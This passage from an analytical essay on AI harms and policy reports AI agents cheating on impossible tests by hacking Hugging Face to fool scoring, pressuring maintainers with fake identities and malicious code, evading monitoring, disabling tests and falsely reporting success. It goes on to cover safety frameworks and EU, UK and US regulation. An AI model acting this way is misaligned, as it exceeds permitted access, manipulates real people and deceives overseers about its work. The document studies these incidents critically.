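The most serious incident so far centred on cheating. In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through tests of hacking ability. It had meant to isolate the agents from one another and had accidentally given some of them impossible tasks. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and the agents gained access to its servers. They seem to have been looking mainly for information about how the test was scored, so they could fool the scoring software.

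Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment and received over a thousand full transcripts. OpenAI could remove confidential material from their report, but they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

At most about 6% of the agents in the tests used the message board. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on it during the main part of the attack joined in, although agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that this was unethical and outside their task. Some agents gave up their own chances of success to gather information for the others, and together they achieved things that a single agent probably could not have. The harm therefore came partly from the agents' interactions with each other.

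AISI, whose researchers had written the sceptical paper on scheming a year earlier, had an incident of its own that month. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July during a routine test of hacking ability. The test gave agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters. Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) adds that agents invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code. AISI knew of no resulting harm.

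AISI had also mistakenly set tasks with no apparent solution, and it thought this had pushed the models towards more drastic methods. According to Cyber Daily, the testers had assumed that models with alignment training did not need an explicit instruction not to manipulate people.

These incidents are the best answer to the complaint that staged tests reveal only what researchers wrote into the scenario. Nobody had scripted the agents' attack on Hugging Face or their deception of a volunteer, and the victims were real. One of the investigators, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack "a major warning shot". But both incidents occurred during tests of hacking ability that involved impossible tasks, so they don't establish how often agents would behave this way in an ordinary office. The causes were also fairly mundane, and checking that every task had a solution and that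 the agents could not reach outside systems might have prevented both incidents.

Neither incident involved blackmail or a model trying to avoid replacement. Lynch and colleagues recount the closest real counterpart to that story. After a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used software library, rejected code from an autonomous agent, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind.

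### Rates in everyday use

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both deception and going beyond what the user had asked for. Like the FDA's database of device failures, the list can't show how often such incidents occur, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without trouble.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real sessions of one common use, software work. In about 2% of them, agents seriously evaded monitoring, and in about 2% they seriously misrepresented their success. Some falsely claimed that a reviewer had approved their work, or quietly disabled tests. At that rate, a company with 1,000 sessions a day would have about 20 cases of each kind daily. The behaviour resembles what researchers found in staged tests but is much less dramatic,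 and its harm adds up across many sessions.

Anthropic has also measured a harm that involves no misbehaving agent. *Who's in Charge?* used automated analysis to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, and about one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, these rates would mean about 76,000 conversations of the first kind and about 300,000 of the second.

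These are numbers of conversations, and one person may account for several. The 76,000 are cases of potential harm, and the study found lower rates of actual disempowerment. Automated analysis can easily exaggerate such a rare problem. If it wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000, about two thirds of the 76,000 would be false alarms. On the other hand, the rate varies widely by subject. Software development made up about 40% of the conversations and carried minimal risk. If it carried none, the rate in all other conversations would be about one in 800.

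Anthropic published both the blackmail study and the study of this more common problem, seven months apart. There seems to be no count of the staff time or news coverage that each received, so it is unclear whether blackmail got more attention. Outsiders have a practical reason to concentrate on staged tests. Anyone who can pay for access to a model can run one, but studying 1.5 million private conversations requires the cooperation of the company that holds them.

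## Which harms laws, codes and company frameworks cover

Safety frameworks, codes and laws are firmer evidence of priorities than published research, because they set out which harms oblige a company to test, withhold or repair a model. Anthropic, for example, could publish its research on blackmail and on users' distorted beliefs without promising to act on either. These documents seldom include reasons for leaving a harm out, but earlier drafts, votes and dates give some clues.

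### Company safety frameworks

Since September 2023, AI companies have published *frontier safety frameworks*, which describe how they will test their most advanced models for severe dangers. Most rely on *capability thresholds*. A company describes a dangerous ability, tests whether a new model has it, and promises stronger safeguards if it does. A model crosses one of OpenAI's thresholds if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools they had in 2021.

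METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists the dangers that twelve companies' frameworks covered in December 2025. Grouping them by subject gives these totals:

| Danger | Frameworks that cover it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | 11 |
| Cyberattack or malware | 11 |
| Loss of control, autonomous AI, or AI that speeds up AI research | 8 |
| Manipulation or persuasion | 2 |
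| Unlawful discrimination | 2 |

The two frameworks that cover discrimination belong to the chipmaker NVIDIA and to Cohere, which sells language models to businesses. NVIDIA lists unlawful discrimination at scale alongside weapons and cyberattacks. Silva and Oduro point out that it sends such cases to an independent ethics committee for review. Cohere's framework covers harm from ordinary use, including illegal discrimination and insecure code, and leaves out biological weapons. But METR found capability thresholds in only nine frameworks, and neither NVIDIA's nor Cohere's was among them, so none of the nine covers discrimination.

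The format is part of the reason. A capability threshold measures what a model can do, whereas discrimination is a difference in how a system treats people and requires no advanced ability. For example, the hospital software that Obermeyer and colleagues audited only predicted costs.

A company could still set a numerical trigger for discrimination. American hiring guidelines from 1978 treated a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it was less than four fifths of the most successful group's rate. If software passes 50% of one group's applicants and 30% of another's, the ratio is 60%, well below the 80% threshold. But the developer of a general-purpose model may not know that a customer will use it to screen applicants, so whoever builds the hiring tool has to do some of this testing.

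The frameworks deal only with severe dangers, and a company that leaves discrimination out of its framework may still test for it under another policy. Some of METR's comparison is also out of date. Anthropic, for instance, has issued five newer versions of its framework, according to METR's *Published company policies*.

Most companies wrote frameworks about misuse and loss of control, but governments had not asked for such a narrow list. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which encouraged companies to publish their policies before that year's summit, named "societal harms" alongside those two as the risks the summit would consider.

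### The EU code and the meaning of "systemic risk"

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Companies that make the most advanced general-purpose models must assess and reduce the models' "systemic risk". In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice, written by independent experts, that explains how to comply.

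The Act's definition of systemic risk has two main conditions. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because of its effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Large-scale discrimination can clearly have such effects, but whether it is specific to the most capable models is much less clear.

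The first draft of the code, in November 2024, listed six systemic risks: cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation and large-scale discrimination. The second draft added a separate list of risks for companies to consider. The third, in March 2025, moved discrimination to that list, which was optional. According to Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional*, this left four risks that companies always had to assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Automated AI research, which worries many people who expect AI to escape human control, was also no longer listed separately.

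Civil society groups objected. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) argued that the Act's own preamble mentions harmful bias and discrimination among the risks that international bodies have identified. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had promised to take account of international approaches, and CDT noted that the 2025 International AI Safety Report counted privacy and environmental risks as systemic. 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) warned that a company that didn't select an optional risk could argue that it had no need to tell businesses building on its model about that risk. The members of the European Parliament who had led negotiations on the Act also wrote to the Commission to protest.

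The experts who chaired the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* based their approach on the first condition in the definition, which they called the "core component" in a statement published with the chapter. On this reading, discrimination doesn't qualify as a systemic risk because much weaker systems discriminate too. The chairs said they expected the duties to apply to only 5 to 15 companies. The third draft called for stricter measures against "uncertain risks of severe harm", which resembles Price's principle that a greater possible disaster needs less proof.

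The drafters' reading fits the wording of the Act, and a preamble can't override a law's articles. But they applied it unevenly. They kept harmful manipulation on the compulsory list, although it doesn't require the most capable model either. A better model may be more persuasive. The critics could also answer that one advanced model may power thousands of hiring tools and repeat the same bias in all of them. That danger comes from the model's reach, which the definition also mentions.

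Of the texts discussed here, this one comes closest to being a case where a systemic harm lost its place on the list while catastrophic harms kept theirs. But a list of risks has no fixed length, so the drafters could have kept discrimination without removing anything else. The drafters also didn't all come from one side of the dispute between safety and ethics. Anka Reuel, one of the vice-chairs, also led the study that found how little AI developers report about their models' social impacts.

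The final code kept the four compulsory risks but also requires companies to look for others. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template for companies, likewise lists the four and then has companies add any other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. A company that concludes its model poses no systemic risk of discrimination does not have to assess discrimination further under this chapter of the code.

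The code's transparency rules apply more widely. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) asked makers of general-purpose models to record their energy use and any steps they had taken against bias in their training data. But the Act's main protection against discrimination is in its duties for high-risk systems, and the EU postponed those duties one year after it published the code.

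### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Companies were supposed to start meeting the duties for many high-risk systems on 2 August 2026. The duties include managing risks, checking training data for bias and arranging human oversight. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that took effect six days before that date, postponed the deadline to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the new deadline is 2 August 2028.

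The delay will affect some systems even after it ends. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), as the Omnibus is formally known, confirms that a company can keep selling a high-risk system without meeting the new duties if it put the same model on the market before the deadline and doesn't significantly change the design. A company that starts selling a hiring tool to private employers in November 2027 could therefore sell that version for years. The delay gives companies sixteen extra months, which is time to launch many more exempt systems.

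The same law bans AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or that make child sexual abuse material. The ban covers "nudification" apps designed for this purpose and other systems that foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images because their makers failed to add reasonable safeguards. Companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

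Nudification is lurid but not a rare edge case. The law's preamble describes large-scale abuse, mainly of women, so nudification is both an aggregate and a distributional harm. The ban also regulates how companies design and sell their systems, rather than requiring someone to judge each image.

Another clause now allows companies, under strict conditions, to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias in any AI system. Previously, only makers of high-risk systems had this permission. The clause does not require companies to look for bias or correct it. Campaigners at Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, fear that companies will use it as an excuse to collect more sensitive data.

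### Why the EU delayed the high-risk rules

The plan to postpone the high-risk rules came before the scandal over nudification, which suggests that vivid cases did not push those rules aside.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the delay |
| Early 2026 | Sexualised images made with Elon Musk's chatbot Grok cause outrage |
| 13 March 2026 | EU governments add a nudification ban to the proposal |
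| Late March 2026 | Parliament backs both the delay and a ban |
| 7 May 2026 | Negotiators agree on the final text |
| 27 July 2026 | The law takes effect |

Khaleej Times' *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026) links the ban to the Grok scandal. The Commission had proposed the delay before the scandal, so the scandal can't have caused it, but the ban may have made the delay easier to pass. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a press release about the final vote, promoted the ban and the delay together. Members approved the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, but that vote can't show how many would have supported the delay alone.

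The Omnibus postponed the duties on hiring and credit but left those on systemic risk from advanced models on schedule. Attention to catastrophe could have contributed to that delay in a less obvious way, by taking up officials' time. The EU's AI Office, which is part of the Commission, had limited staff. The chairs of the code's safety chapter wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team responsible for the Act to 200. Work on the code left officials less time for guidance on high-risk systems. This explanation is plausible, but nobody seems to have published the staffing records needed to test it.

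The Commission gave a different reason: companies lacked the technical standards they needed. The Act sets general duties, such as an appropriate level of accuracy, and standards turn these into measurable criteria. European standards organisations, not the AI Office, were responsible for writing most of the standards, which were late. Many national governments were also slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules. Biometric Update's *EU Parliament backs delaying AI Act deadlines for biometrics, high-risk applications* adds that the Commission missed its February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

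Parliament gave much the same explanation. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, which reports its March vote, describes the delay as a way to make sure standards and guidance are ready. The Commission's original proposal fitted this reason well because it would have started the duties six or twelve months after the necessary support became available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates.

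The lack of standards explains less of the rest of the package. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, reports the Commission's estimate that its proposed changes to the Act could save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. More than half of that, €222.75 million, would come from loosening a duty to make sure staff understand AI, a duty unrelated to standards for high-risk systems. The Commission also skipped a separate impact assessment because it considered the changes technical.

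Industry had lobbied hard for a delay. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) compares the proposal with companies' requests. DigitalEurope, a trade association that includes the largest technology companies, wanted the high-risk duties to apply no earlier than 12 months after the standards were published. Meta wanted enforcement of the whole Act paused. The two groups put the digital industry's yearly spending on lobbying in the EU at €151 million, up from €113 million in 2023.

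Missing standards gave companies and officials the same reason to want more time, so their similar wording doesn't prove that lobbyists wrote the policy. But the law firm Slaughter and May says in *EU announces major digital and data simplification package* that the Commission firmly denied any plan to delay the Act, then changed course after intense lobbying and perceived pressure from the Trump administration. A Commission official insisted that "simplification is not deregulation" (Cyprus Mail, *EU to delay high risk AI rules until 2027*, 2025).

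The final dates are partial evidence that missing standards were not lawmakers' only concern. Lawmakers could have kept the Commission's link, with the duties starting soon after the standards were ready. They chose fixed dates of December 2027 and August 2028, so the duties will wait even if the standards arrive early. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, had asked for exactly those dates. Governments and Parliament had a respectable reason to agree, since fixed dates make planning easier, and they refused telecoms companies' request for a longer delay.

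The best explanation is therefore that missing standards created a real problem, and that the Commission, eager to make Europe more competitive, chose a solution that industry liked. Niestadt traces this competitiveness agenda to February 2025, when the Commission promised to cut regulatory burdens. The Grok scandal came almost a year later.

### Britain's institute changes its name

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. On 14 February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Its priorities would include AI's use in chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

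The government explicitly chose to leave out a systemic harm while keeping catastrophic ones. But it also kept fraud and child sexual abuse, which are common crimes with many victims, so it was favoring security over fairness more than rare disasters over everyday harm.

The timing also suggests that the reasons were political. Earlier that week, Britain and the United States had both declined to sign a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI at a summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance warned against heavy regulation. The British government was promoting AI as a source of economic growth, and both "safety" and "bias" had become awkward words. Fear of extinction alone is unlikely to have led it to remove "safety" from the institute's name.

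### American orders and state laws

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered both catastrophic risks and bias. It required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. It also directed agencies to give landlords, benefit programmes and federal contractors guidance on avoiding algorithmic discrimination. President Trump revoked the entire order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

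Only the security work clearly resumed. In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan called for testing advanced models for national security risks, including cyberattack and biological weapons. It also called for the federal standards agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guide to managing AI risk. In June 2026 another order set out a voluntary framework under which the government could examine top models up to 30 days before release.

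Silva and Oduro blame the political and financial influence of AI safety for turning politicians away from harms that already affect the public. Events in the United States give them some support, since officials ended up testing for catastrophic risks after the work on bias was dropped. But the administration was cutting diversity policies across the government, including in areas unrelated to AI. It would probably have removed them from AI policy even if nobody had warned of extinction. At most, the safety agenda gave it a way to act on AI without addressing discrimination.

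States have more often combined rules on catastrophic risk with rules on discrimination. In September 2025 California passed Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish the previously voluntary frameworks. Each framework must explain, among other things, how the developer decides whether a model could pose a "catastrophic risk". Two days after Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill, California regulations against discrimination by automated hiring systems took effect. New York passed its own law on advanced models that December, while New York City kept its requirement for yearly bias audits of hiring software.

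Senate Bill 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes most systemic harm. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If a chatbot contributed to 500 deaths through separate conversations, those deaths would not meet the definition, although other laws might apply. A legislature could cover aggregate harm by counting injuries over a year instead.

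Newsom also vetoed a bill in October 2025 that would have restricted employers' use of automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. He thought it too broad and pointed to regulations already under way. A year earlier, he had signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, which he also considered too sweeping. His decisions to sign the catastrophe law and veto the workplace bill look like concern about catastrophe crowding out other harms only if the previous year's decisions are ignored.

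In 2024, Colorado passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and other services. Businesses complained about the cost, and in August 2025 legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026. Colorado had no law on frontier models, so legislators were not making room for catastrophe rules. In December 2025, President Trump singled out the discrimination law in an order against state regulation of AI, arguing that it might force models to produce false results to avoid treating groups differently.
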